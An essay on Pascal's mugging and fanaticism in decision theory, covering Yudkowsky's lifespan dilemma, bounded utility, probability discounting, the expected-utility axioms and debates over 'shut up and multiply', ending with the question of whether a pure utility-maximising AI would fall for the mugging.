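Pascal has reason to distrust both his reluctance to pay and his habit of multiplying probabilities by payoffs, but he can work out what each implies and see which he is willing to keep. Yudkowsky, who had refused his own mugger in 2007, devised a harder test in 2009.

### 2.3 billion good deals

In *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines that you have an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, a number with ten billion zeros, and will otherwise die within an hour. A salesman for a powerful being called Omega offers you a trade. For a penny, he will replace your lifespan with ten to the power of that lifespan, but multiply your chance of survival by 0.999999, which lowers it to 79.99992 per cent. The number of zeros in your lifespan would rise from ten billion to 10^(10^10). He then keeps offering you the same trade for free.

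After *n* trades your chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ. Each trade lowers the natural logarithm of that chance by almost exactly 10⁻⁶, so bringing it down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ takes

n = ln(0.8 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.3 billion trades.

The lifespan on offer is then a tower of exponents containing 2,302,360,800 tens, but you will almost certainly be dead within the hour. At one trade a second, reaching that point would take 73 years, though your chance of survival would fall below the 10⁻¹⁶ odds of Bostrom's mugger after about fourteen months.

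Ordinary diminishing returns do not justify the refusal. Even if a life were worth only the logarithm of its length, the first trade would raise its worth from 10 billion to 10^(10^10). Someone whose utility grew far more slowly, by one unit for each extra ten in the tower, would stop after about a million trades, with a 29 per cent chance of survival. But the salesman can switch to faster-growing functions, and he offers to reduce the probability by even less each time.

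Yudkowsky built the dilemma on an argument by Wei Dai. Dai pointed out that if your utility rises without limit as your life gets longer, you must be willing to swap an 80 per cent chance of a very long life for a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of some much longer one. Dai took this as a reason to reject unbounded utility. Someone who favours unbounded utility might deny that they would make the swap, but Yudkowsky's sequence of small trades makes that harder, because they have to say which trade they would refuse. If they accept every trade and regret it, the salesman will sell them their original 80 per cent chance for another penny, leaving them with the same chance they started with and two cents less.

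Yudkowsky thinks several similar puzzles have obvious answers, but this one confuses him. The more he questions his intuitions about it, the stranger they get.

### Stopping at an arbitrary trade

One commenter's solution was to "just arbitrarily refuse some step". On this view, the pleasant feeling that comes with each trade is produced by brain chemistry, and such feelings need not form consistent preferences, so everyone has to draw some arbitrary lines.

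That is good practical advice, because stopping after 10,000 trades lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point and still leaves a lifespan too large to write without towers of exponents. The online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* makes a similar point about a trader who gives up 0.1 per cent of his chances each time for ten times as many years. He could have stopped with a better than 99 per cent chance of getting ten billion years.

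But stopping somewhere is different from thinking it best to stop there. If a billionaire offers to give you any sum you name, the number you stop at will be arbitrary, and you would still agree that a larger one would have been better. The lifespan trader, however, thinks that two billion more trades would leave him much worse off, so at some point the trades must stop being improvements, even though the ones around that point look just as attractive as the first. If he wants to keep his view of the final gamble, he must give up either the idea that every such trade is a good one or the idea that a chain of improvements leads to something better.

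### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that this predicament does not depend on Yudkowsky's numbers or on lifespans. They call a theory *reckless* if it is fanatical about some good, such as years of happy life or lives saved. They call it *timid* if, for any percentage, however small, there is some payoff x and some probability p such that no finite payoff is better than a chance p of x if its probability is that percentage lower than p.

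Suppose a theory is not timid. Then we can always cut a payoff's probability by some fixed percentage, say 0.1%, and make up for it by increasing the payoff enough. We start with a payoff of x for certain. Some larger payoff x₁ with probability 0.999 is better, some still larger payoff x₂ with probability 0.999² is better than that, and so on. After enough trades, the probability falls below any given positive number. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than x for certain, and raising its probability to the given number can only improve it, so the theory is reckless.

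In their illustration, a dying person holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket gives a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of 10^50,000 years.

A person could approve of every trade and still reject the last gamble by giving up transitivity, but the trader who pays Omega two cents to end up with what they started with has also given up transitivity. Anyone who wants to keep both transitivity and the refusal has to be timid, which means rejecting at least one of the trades. The two main ways of being timid each turn the refusal into a rule.

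### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility is the orthodox rule. It allows the lifespan trader to refuse the first offer, since the utility of 10^(10^10) years may already be so close to the upper bound that a longer life would add almost nothing.

Barrett objects that a ceiling on utility would lead donors to choose badly. In *Likely Utopia*, his version of the case, the research project has a 90 per cent chance of success. If saving 1,000 lives already takes utility almost to its ceiling, the research's 10²⁷ lives can add almost nothing more, so the ceiling implies that a donor should still choose the malaria charity.

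However, this only rules out ceilings that come very soon. Suppose each extra trillion lives saved halves the remaining distance to the ceiling. Saving 1,000 lives then closes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the distance, and saving 10²⁷ closes practically all of it. The donor therefore funds the research if its chance of success is above about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means funding it at 90 per cent and choosing the charity at 10⁻¹⁸. Barrett wants both verdicts, and the donor would reach them if halving the distance took anywhere from about 300 to about 7 × 10²⁰ lives.

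Barrett's other case is more damaging. You are almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that it contains only you. *Big if Big* adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is big, and *Small if Small* adds one life if it is small. With the trillion-life ceiling, the rule correctly prefers *Big if Big*. But if the big world contained 200 trillion people, only about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ of the original distance to the ceiling would remain, and no number of extra lives could add more than that. One more life in the small world would add about 7 × 10⁻¹³, which is still worth 7 × 10⁻³¹ after multiplying by its 10⁻¹⁸ probability. The rule therefore prefers a tiny chance of adding one life to a near-certainty of adding 10⁶⁰, which Barrett fairly calls worse than fanatical. Raising the ceiling only means that the problem starts in a larger world.

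A ceiling can also cause trouble within one person's life. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that brings 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss brings 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already nearly as good as life can get, one extra hour of misery outweighs all the extra years. Limits on how bad things can get seem even worse. If the suffering of ten billion people is close to the limit, it could be right to risk 10⁸⁰ people suffering instead, for an even chance of giving somebody else one more enjoyable day.

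These objections have more force against the donor than against Bostrom's Pascal. Pascal might honestly say that a million happy years would be about as much as he could want, and few people would think he was mistaken. The donor has to act as though a stranger's life counts for less because many other people exist, perhaps in another galaxy, which is much harder to justify to the stranger.

### Ignoring what is unlikely

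Probability discounting leaves value unlimited and ignores small probabilities instead. It has to specify what the small probabilities are probabilities *of*.

The simplest rule ignores any outcome that is too improbable. Its recommendations depend on how finely we describe the outcomes, as with the instants at which Hiller and Hasan's mugger might strike. Nicholas Smith defended a rule of this kind in 2014. But Wilkinson points out that, on the interpretation Smith prefers, the threshold is always lower than the probability of the least likely outcome in any gamble with finitely many outcomes. The rule therefore handles the St Petersburg game, which has infinitely many outcomes, but gives no reason to refuse a mugger's offer, which has only two.

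Under Bradley Monton's threshold of 1 in two quadrillion, Pascal can keep his wallet, because his probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is a fifth of that. Martin Smith, like Kaczmarek, would dismiss possibilities for being far-fetched instead of setting a numerical threshold.

A more careful rule, *tail discounting*, ignores the extremes of a gamble. A result is in the right tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is below it. The donor compares options by their expected value without the tails, and looks at the tails only to break a tie. This avoids the problem of how finely to describe outcomes, because dividing a good result into a trillion varieties does not change the chance of doing at least that well.

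But suppose there is already a 1 per cent chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever the donor does. Barrett's figures for the total number of lives are then as follows.

| Probability | 0.99 − 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the charity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10²⁷ + 1,000 |
| Fund the research | 0 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |

With the research, the chance of at least 10²⁷ lives is now slightly above 1 per cent, so that result is no longer in the tail. The extra 10⁻¹⁸ of probability counts in full and is worth a billion lives. Under tail discounting, the donor should therefore fund the research, even though the donation does exactly what it did before.

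Barrett therefore prefers *difference-making discounting*, which resembles rules that Kosonen and Pietro Cibinel have discussed. The donor first subtracts whatever would have happened anyway, then ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference. The 1 per cent chance drops out, and the donor can choose the charity again.

Neither rule protects the lifespan trader much. If he otherwise maximises expected value, he should keep trading while his chance of survival stays above the threshold. With Monton's threshold, he would make about 35 million trades and end up with a 1 in two quadrillion chance of surviving the hour. Even Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 allows 9 million trades. Most people who recoil from the final gamble would surely recoil from a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival too, so discounting does not explain their reaction.

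The threshold also creates an odd discontinuity. Beckstead and Thomas note that if the chance of improving 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, tail discounting ranks it no higher than a minutely better chance of improving one life. Barrett replies that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Similarly, no small reduction ever seems to make a probability negligible, yet some probabilities clearly are negligible and others clearly are not. This explains well why nobody can point to the trade they would refuse. It also improves on the commenter's answer, because the trader can now say that the trades stop being improvements somewhere in the vague region, although he still has to explain the millions of trades he makes before he reaches it.

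### Changing one's mind whatever the answer

People who discount small probabilities can refuse an offer that they would accept after learning more, whatever they learned. Barrett describes two boxes, *Safe* and *Risky*, and uses an artificially high discounting threshold of 5 per cent to keep the numbers simple. Both boxes have a 10 per cent chance of being winners together, in which case *Safe* contains $1,000 and *Risky* has an even chance of containing $1 million or nothing. If both are losers, *Safe* contains $10 and *Risky* contains $20.

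Risky has a 5 per cent chance of holding $1 million, but the discounter ignores that chance and values Risky at $20. Safe is worth $109 on average, so he pays a little to have it instead. Then he finds out whether the boxes are winners. If they are, Risky has a 50 per cent chance of holding $1 million, which is too high for him to ignore. If they are losers, Risky holds $20 and Safe holds $10. Either way he pays again to switch to Risky, which he could have had for free at the start. Decision theorists call such a sequence a *money pump*.

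Foreseeing this does not stop him from paying. If he can pay for Safe now or choose either box for free after hearing the answer, he will pay now, because he doesn't yet want Risky and knows he would choose it once he was better informed.

Another weakness of difference-making discounting is that each trade changes the starting point for the next. Someone with $1 million for certain will accept an extra $50 for a 5 percentage point lower chance of the million, since he ignores a loss that improbable. He then accepts the same trade again. He now has a 90 per cent chance of the million, and he will give up the $100 he gained because certainty is worth far more to him. If each trade carries a small fee, he has paid three fees to return to where he began. The lifespan trader would likewise accept millions of offers, then pay a penny to get back his original 80 per cent chance.

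People with bounded utility can avoid these traps, which is a strong point in favour of bounded utility. Some people who discount small probabilities would reply that one should just make a plan at the start and stick to it.

### What a fanatic has to accept

Barrett's two objections to fanaticism, about the St Petersburg gamble and about infinite value, apply even to fanatics who don't maximise expected value. Beckstead and Thomas show this for the St Petersburg objection by building a similar gamble from the fanatic's own preferences. A fanatic must prefer a ½ chance of saving some larger number of lives to saving one life for certain, a ¼ chance of saving some still larger number to saving the previous number for certain, and so on. For someone who counts lives equally and multiplies them by their probability of being saved, the numbers could be 3, 13, 105 and 1,681, because half of 3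 is more than 1, a quarter of 13 is more than 3, an eighth of 105 is more than 13, and a sixteenth of 1,681 is more than 105.

A single gamble can combine them, with a ½ chance of saving 3 lives, a ¼ chance of saving 13, an ⅛ chance of saving 105, and so on for ever. It is at least as good as the ¼ chance of 13 alone, which is better than 3 for certain, and at least as good as the ⅛ chance of 105 alone, which is better than 13 for certain. By the same reasoning, the gamble is better than every result it could have, so the fanatic can be sure in advance of being disappointed, however many lives are saved.

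That leads to a money pump of its own, which Barrett takes from Russell and Isaacs. A fanatic who values money without limit owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game played for money. For a small fee, he swaps it for a ticket to a second game, played with a separate coin, that pays $1 more at every stage. The second game is then played, and he wins some finite amount. His old ticket is worth more to him than any finite amount, so he will pay whatever he is asked to get it back. The discounter lost a few small fees, whereas the fanatic's potential losses are unlimited. However, this pump needs a game with infinitely many possible prizes, which no real casino could offer, while the discounter's pump needs only two boxes.

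The objection about infinite value requires even fewer assumptions. For any finite good and any probability, a fanatic prefers some finite prize at those odds, and an infinite prize at the same odds is better. He therefore prefers any chance of an infinite prize to any finite good, which goes further than ordinary fanaticism. If the mugger offers a finite number of days, the fanatic may decide to keep his wallet once he learns that the odds are bad enough, but if the mugger offers eternity, he will refuse only if he is certain he won't get it. With slightly stronger assumptions, Beckstead and Thomas show that he must also prefer the option with the higher chance of an infinite reward, however small the difference and whatever finite good he gives up.

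Perhaps infinite prospects usually cancel out, much as Hiller and Hasan's Pascal thought his possible rewards did. Beckstead and Thomas allow that eating cake may be as likely as eating ice cream to bring about infinite value, but Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances were exactly equal in every choice.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that even people who doubt fanaticism should be guided by it if they give it any credence at all, because the infinite stakes it recognises will outweigh everything else. Beckstead and Thomas had reached a similar conclusion about people who maximise expected utility when uncertain between theories. But weighing theories that way is already fanatical. Someone who ignores a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of a reward could just as well ignore a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that a theory is true, although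 this won't help people who think fanaticism has a serious chance of being right.

### Ancient Egypt

Wilkinson thinks his most compelling arguments are about consistency. One updates Derek Parfit's objection to the view that we should maximise average welfare. On that view, whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd. Wilkinson argues that if people reject fanaticism, what they should do also depends on remote events they can't affect.

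In a small example of Barrett's, a donor can save one life for certain or take a one-in-five chance of saving 1,000, where one in five stands in for a tiny probability. Suppose the donor prefers saving one life for certain and is also unsure how many good lives there were in some Egyptian village, as the third row shows.

| Probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
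| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Egyptian village | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot plus village | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing plus village | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the village included, both options have a one-in-five chance of each total from 1 to 4 lives. In the remaining fifth of cases, the total is 1,000 lives with the long shot and only 5 with the sure thing. The long shot *stochastically dominates* the sure thing, meaning it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any total and a better chance of reaching some. If the donor cares about total outcomes and their probabilities, he must now choose the long shot. If an archaeologist then proved that the village had always been empty, he would switch back to the sure thing.

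Fanatics face this problem too. Barrett adapts an example of Russell's in which a pointer is equally likely to land left or right. If it lands left, one project creates 2 lives. If it lands right, coin tosses decide whether the project creates 4, 8, 16 or more, with each number half as likely as the one before. A second project does the same with left and right reversed. Both have the same chance of creating any given number of lives, so they seem equally good. Now suppose a copy of the first project, tied to the same pointer and coin, is already under way somewhere beyond our reach. Adding the first project produces totals of 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, while adding the second produces 6, 10, 18, 34 and so on, with the same probabilities. The second is then clearly better, because of a copy that nobody can affect. Anyone who sets no limit on the value of lives has to choose whether to judge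 projects by the total outcome or by the difference they make.

Barrett chooses to rank options by the difference he makes rather than by the overall outcome. He would save the one life whatever happened in Egypt, and accept that the overall prospect is sometimes worse by the ordinary standard of stochastic dominance. That seems defensible only if a donor is responsible for his contribution and not for the state of the world, and that claim is disputed.

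### Small changes in probability

Donors and voters rarely choose simply between a sure benefit and a long shot. Tarsney (2023) observes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that a candidate usually has a decent chance of winning already, and one more vote raises it very slightly. If it is wrong to give up a sure benefit for a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of utopia, it seems equally wrong to give it up to raise the chance of utopia from 50 per cent to 50 per cent plus 10⁻¹⁸.

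But refusing in every such case can leave someone certain to save fewer lives. Suppose she always prefers saving one more life for certain to a 1 percentage point higher chance of any better result, however much better. One of 100 equally likely lottery tickets will be drawn, and each would save 101 lives. We offer to add one life to every ticket and take 101 lives away from the first. She accepts, since the extra life is certain and the loss has only a 1 per cent chance of mattering. We make the same offer for the second ticket, then the third, and so on through all 100. Every ticket has now gained 100 lives and lost 101, so by accepting each offer she has gone from saving 101 lives for certain to saving 100.

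Tarsney's proof works for any threshold and any kind of improvement, as long as every outcome could be bettered. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the circle of preferences would take at least 10¹⁵ steps, so nobody could lead a person round it in practice, but she would still have to hold preferences that she knows are circular. A person with bounded utility avoids the circle, but she must sometimes pursue small changes in probability too. If she thinks humanity will probably have a wonderful future, her utility may be so close to its upper bound that saving a life adds almost nothing, and she may then prefer a minute reduction in the risk of extinction.

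Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should accept a middle position, on which reason requires neither fanatical preferences nor the opposite. He develops this position in a later book, *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026), where he also argues that in real circumstances any view that satisfies a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by expected value. The Egyptian village example shows how uncertainty about things we can't affect could have this result. For Barrett's original donor, the same construction would need uncertainty spread over a range of about 10²¹ lives, which is not absurd for someone who has no idea how much life the universe contains. The village example is rigged, however, because the village is empty exactly when the long shot succeeds. Tarsney himself allows people to refuse when the odds are extreme enough.

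### What happens to each intuition

Careful thought weakens the intuition that each of Omega's trades is a good deal. The intuition is very hard to doubt when the chance of survival is 80 per cent, but it is much less compelling at the thirty-millionth trade, when the chance is about 1 in 13 trillion and the trade would make it smaller still. People who feel sure about every trade are probably picturing the early ones. They can keep most of the intuition by accepting a slightly smaller chance of something much better only while the chance is still substantial.

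The intuition against the final gamble holds up better, but only in a narrower form. A person can consistently refuse to swap a good life for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of a longer one by putting a ceiling on how much the extra years matter. But the same person can't refuse every small change in probability without having circular preferences. A donor who wants to refuse on other people's behalf has to accept either a ceiling on how much their lives count or a probability threshold that sometimes makes him pay to avoid information.

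Careful thought has not led people to agree about refusing. Barrett says his conviction against fanaticism has grown stronger, Wilkinson overcame his, Tarsney ended up in between, and Yudkowsky was left confused. All of them understood the arithmetic, so a refusal that survives reflection need not come from a failure to multiply probability by value. Multiplying also has a problem, since a fanatic who does it consistently ends up preferring a lottery ticket to any prize the ticket could win.

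## Can the rule of maximising expected utility override what a person wants?

A fanatic who prefers a lottery ticket to every prize it could win may accept this because he trusts the rule of maximising expected utility more than his own discomfort. In posts and comments on LessWrong in 2011, XiXiDu thought this was backwards, and feared that someone who always obeys the rules of rational choice can end up pursuing something other than what they want.

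### One formula in place of many wants

XiXiDu described this as a history in which people first chose by gut feeling. Probability theory improved on that, but it couldn't determine which goals were worth pursuing, so people added utilities to measure how much they wanted each outcome. Many of the numbers still came from gut feeling, so theorists turned to Solomonoff induction to eliminate it altogether. The calculations then began to imply choices that seemed plainly wrong, and people came to use them only when the results looked reasonable, which meant relying on gut feeling again.

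XiXiDu was more worried about people who keep obeying the calculations. Such a person starts with many aims, such as friendships, a marriage and a career. Once they rank everything by expected utility, the aim with the largest conceivable payoff can outweigh all the others, which then matter only as means to it. XiXiDu feared that "the mugger is often our own imagination," since people can always imagine a larger payoff, and it needs no minimum amount of evidence to enter the calculation.

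Few people would leave a partner to make a crowd of disapproving strangers happier in total. XiXiDu took this as a sign that people already put informal limits on the rule of maximising expected utility, and wanted to know where those limits lie. A defender of the rule could say that these people assign a very high utility to staying. XiXiDu complained that anyone can escape an unwelcome result this way.

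One reader replied that they didn't trust their brain's estimates of massive utility enough to let them dominate every second of life. Another regarded maximising expected utility as a preference, fairly sane but as arbitrary as any other. If so, a person who on reflection wants to maximise expected utility loses nothing by paying the mugger, since paying is what they want. Someone who doesn't want to maximise it needs a reason to adopt the rule, and the reason usually given is a theorem.

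### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented the theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions, or *axioms*:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
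- *Continuity*: if they prefer A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- *Independence*: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, when both gambles give C otherwise.

Such a person always chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which we can work out from their choices. We set the utility of losing the wallet at 0 and of keeping it at 1. To find the utility of a better prize, we find the odds at which Pascal is indifferent between keeping the wallet and staking it on the prize. If those odds are 1 in 50, the prize has a utility of 50, because 1/50 × 50 = 1.

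Independence extends this to complicated gambles by letting us replace each possible result with an equally good mixture of the same top prize and losing the wallet. Every gamble then reduces to a single overall chance of the top prize, and Pascal prefers the gamble with the higher chance. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, apart from a change of scale.

The utilities therefore summarise what Pascal would choose, and the theorem doesn't determine what he should value. *On expected utility, part 2* illustrates this with a gardener who would like to go for a walk but has heard that deer may eat the garden. If saving the garden is worth giving up ten walks, the gardener should go out only if the chance of deer is below 10 per cent. The theory doesn't set the garden's worth at ten walks. The axioms also don't mention days or lives, or require that twice as many days have twice the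 utility.

Someone might still question the axioms. *Why you must maximize expected utility* compares a perfect reasoner to a Carnot engine, an ideal engine that nobody can build but that engineers can still learn from. That is a fair defence of the axioms as an ideal, but they don't determine what a person should want.

Completeness is perhaps the easiest axiom to doubt, since Pascal may have no settled preference between his wallet and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days. Suppose he can't choose, and still can't after the mugger adds a coin to the offer. Then he wasn't indifferent before, or he would now prefer the offer. A contributor to the debate *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?* points out that an improvement can be real but negligible. The contributor thinks a dollar plus a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of another dollar is clearly better than a dollar alone, but feels practically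 indifferent between the two. A coin is much easier to notice than that, so Pascal's hesitation could still be a gap in his preferences rather than practical indifference.

### A ceiling of ten quadrillion wallets

Suppose Pascal meets all four conditions and refuses every prize the mugger could name at odds of 10⁻¹⁶. Paying gives him a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of the prize's utility, U, and otherwise 0, while keeping the wallet gives him 1. His refusals imply that

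10⁻¹⁶ × U ≤ 1, and so U ≤ 10¹⁶.

His refusal shows only that no prize is worth more to him than ten quadrillion times the value of keeping his wallet. If the wallet is worth one happy day, his utility could rise in proportion to his happy days for 10¹⁶ days, or about 27 trillion years, before levelling off. His refusal is coherent, and it contradicts only the part of his creed that says utility keeps rising in proportion to days without limit.

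With a ceiling this high, Pascal would act like someone with no ceiling in almost every choice he made. Suppose he starts with one day and is repeatedly offered a coin toss for double or nothing. He would be indifferent to the first 53 tosses, since 2⁵³ is below 10¹⁶, and would turn down the 54th. *On expected utility, part 2* uses a similar chain to defend taking long shots. If someone is always indifferent between saving some number of people and an even chance of saving twice as many, then after seven tosses they should be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8 per cent chance of saving 128. The essay acknowledges that the chain leads to fanaticism if utility has no limit.

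Refusing at better odds implies a lower ceiling on utility. Someone who refused every prize at odds of 1 in 1,000 would not give up their wallet for medicine that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving their child. Few parents would stand by that, so most would have to revise either the general refusal or their preference for the medicine, and the axioms don't determine which.

All this assumes that 10⁻¹⁶ is Pascal's real credence. A gardener who stays at home might think the deer 1 per cent likely to come and the garden worth 150 walks, or think the deer 10 per cent likely to come and the garden worth 15, so his choice alone doesn't reveal his credence. *On expected utility, part 2* suggests separating probability from utility by comparing the doubtful event with a draw from an urn. Similarly, we could ask Pascal whether he would rather receive a fortune if the mugger proves honest or if 53 coin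 tosses all land heads, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. If he prefers to bet on the coins, he thinks the mugger is less likely to be honest than he said.

Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, is puzzled that people speak of "the" expected value of a project as if it were an objective feature of the world. The 100 expected days in Bostrom's dialogue depend on Pascal's own statements about his credence and how he values days. He can withdraw either statement without rejecting the theorem.

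A formula replaces a person's wants when someone writes down a simple utility function (such as one unit per life, however many lives there are) and then treats its results as binding. The theorem itself doesn't do this. XiXiDu imagined a stranger who offers to simulate 3^^^^3 copies of you, all with their deepest wishes satisfied, if you kneel and kiss his feet. One commenter replied that they would value that many satisfied copies less than twice as much as two. Someone with that utility function can refuse the offer and still maximise expected utility.

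XiXiDu's charge is more damaging against the independence axiom. Suppose a parent with one toy and two children would rather toss a coin than give the toy to either child outright. If the results differ only in which child gets the toy, independence rules out this preference, because a mixture of two equally good results can't be better than both. The parent can avoid the problem by treating "won it fairly" as a different result from "got it as a favour", but a theorist who allows every such redescription can make any behaviour fit the theory. Pascal may also care about having a decent chance of getting something for his money. The rule overrides that preference if we leave it out of the results, but if we include it, he may be able to refuse the offer and still maximise expected utility.

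### Shut up and multiply

Yudkowsky wanted people to let the calculation override some of their feelings. In a passage reproduced on LessWrong's page *Shut up and multiply*, he writes that discomfort with a plan "isn't even a feather in the scales, when a life is at stake". *Shut up and multiply* adds that scope insensitivity and other biases can make the right answer seem horrifying, and that intuition is not the most reliable guide to which policies work best.

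*Humanizing Expected Value* (2025) makes the same case more gently. A disease will kill 5 million people within ten years. You could become a doctor and cure 500 of them, or a researcher with a 0.1 per cent chance of curing everyone. Many people would be prouder of the first career, because the second will almost certainly save nobody. But each patient's chance of survival is 0.01 per cent if you become a doctor and 0.1 per cent if you become a researcher. Every patient would want you to do research, so choosing medicine to be sure of saving someone puts your satisfaction ahead of their lives.

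The essay sets Pascal's mugging aside, but a commenter asked where the line falls. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 5 trillion people has the same expected value as the researcher's chance of saving 5 million. Another commenter thought the line might fall where doubts about the numbers become the main consideration. If the numbers are certain, however, the argument has no obvious stopping point. Suppose 10²⁷ people are dying, and a donor can either save 1,000 of them, chosen at random, or take a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of saving them all. Each person's chance of survival is 10⁻²⁴ in the first case and 10⁻¹⁸ in the second, a million times better. A donor whose utility levels off early enough would still save the 1,000. Kosonen (2022) raises this kind of problem in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, showing that bounded theories, combined with adding up everyone's welfare, can favour prospects that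 are better for no one and worse for some.

In Barrett's case, though, the 10²⁷ people will exist only if the research succeeds, while the 1,000 are alive now and would all want the donor to choose the charity. The argument is weaker still for Bostrom's Pascal, because the days at stake are his own and he is the only beneficiary to consult. If he would rather keep his wallet, then to "shut up and multiply" he must set aside his preference in order to benefit himself.

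Yudkowsky's other argument is that people who break the rule will reverse their own choices. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates this with a money pump like the lifespan trader's, in which someone with intransitive preferences pays a penny and ends up with the slice of pizza they started with.

Yudkowsky's example concerns independence and adapts a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer $24,000 for certain to a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33 per cent chance of $27,000 to a 34 per cent chance of $24,000. The second pair multiplies every chance in the first by 0.34, so independence requires the same choice in both. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents reversed their choices in a similar way.

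To exploit this, Yudkowsky rolls a hundred-sided die at noon and ends the game if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch determines at 12:05 whether you get the certain $24,000 or the gamble on $27,000. Before noon you pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game continues, you pay another penny to set it back.

Losing two cents matters little to someone who really holds the preference, though a trader could raise the stakes. The reversal also affects only people who give certainty a special weight. If Pascal's utility has a ceiling of 10¹⁶, his preferences satisfy independence and he will never touch the switch twice. The example therefore casts doubt on one motive for keeping the wallet without giving him a reason to hand it over.

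### Dividing instead

Wei Dai, whose argument lay behind the lifespan dilemma, pointed out that one can also "shut up and divide". Yudkowsky multiplied his concern for one person by the number of people and arrived at an enormous concern for humanity. Dai noticed that his concern for humanity was limited, divided it by the number of people, and concluded that he should care very little about any random stranger. Both made their feelings consistent, but the arithmetic doesn't settle which feeling to start from.

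Dai also compared scope insensitivity with boredom. People would pay much less than a hundred times the price of a cinema ticket to see the same film a hundred times, and nobody tells them they should multiply the value of one viewing by a hundred. The comparison seems to miss an important difference, since a film matters to the viewer only for the enjoyment it gives, while a stranger's life matters to the stranger whatever the donor feels. Dai allowed that some people value lives apart from their own feelings, but he bet that people who reflected carefully would become more empathetic without coming to value lives in strict proportion to their number.

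Even someone who agrees with Dai should multiply most of the time, as one reader's comment implies. Suppose the value of lives rises only with the square root of how many people are alive. With 8 billion people already alive, saving four more is almost exactly four times as good as saving one, so this donor has no excuse for giving the same amount to save one person or four. Yet the donor can still turn down Barrett's research:

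Save 1,000 people: √(8,000,001,000) − √(8,000,000,000) ≈ 0.0056

Fund the research: 10⁻¹⁸ × √(10²⁷) ≈ 0.00003

A large enough prize would still change the answer, but the example shows that multiplying faithfully in everyday cases doesn't commit anyone to multiplying by 10²⁷.

### Consistency as one wish among several

The blogger Scott Alexander questions whether consistency should always take priority. In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, he imagines asking Bob how long a homeless man should spend in prison for stealing $1,000. Bob says ten years. After forgetting the question, Bob says a hedge fund manager should spend five years in prison for stealing $1 million. If shown both answers, he will probably admit to prejudice and change them. Alexander describes Bob as having several tendencies instead of one fixed preference about sentencing. Bob changes his answers because he endorses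 his tendency towards consistency more strongly than either answer.

The same process can lead to the opposite result in Pascal's mugging. Alexander thinks one must give up one of three beliefs: that multiplication works, that one shouldn't pay, or that one should always be consistent. He finds consistency "the weakest link in the chain", and he doubts that inconsistency always costs money. Someone who thinks a coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads and a two-thirds chance of landing tails should accept a pair of bets that together lose a dollar either way, but they can keep the dollar by declining the bets.

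One commenter objected that correct beliefs must be consistent, but that you can't make your beliefs correct just by dropping some until the rest are consistent. Another suggested that people who refuse to pay are betting that there is a better formula that is consistent and lets them refuse. That seems a fairer description of Yudkowsky, who refused to pay in 2007 and kept looking for a theory that would explain why.

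A third commenter described trying the offer on a stranger. A friend promised the man that if he gave them $5, a package with $50,000 would appear on his doorstep the next morning. The man had only $5 and needed it to get home, so the friend added a free cab ride. After five or ten minutes he was very close to paying, and stopped only because the commenter burst out laughing. The man later said that the logic had made sense to him.

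We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens, and the friend's acting may have mattered more than the logic. But it illustrates XiXiDu's fear well, since the man nearly gave up his fare home because of an argument he couldn't fault. Alexander has argued elsewhere that people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in some field are right not to act on an argument just because they can't refute it. They will also ignore some sound arguments this way, perhaps including Wilkinson's. That seems acceptable in an alley, where arguments for handing over money are usually bad.

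### An agent with no reluctance

In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky also asked whether an AI without human instincts would fall for the mugging. Such an agent might have only a utility function, some evidence and a prior based on program length, as in Solomonoff induction. Under that prior, an outcome with a short description can have a utility so large that its expected utility is still huge after multiplying by its low probability.

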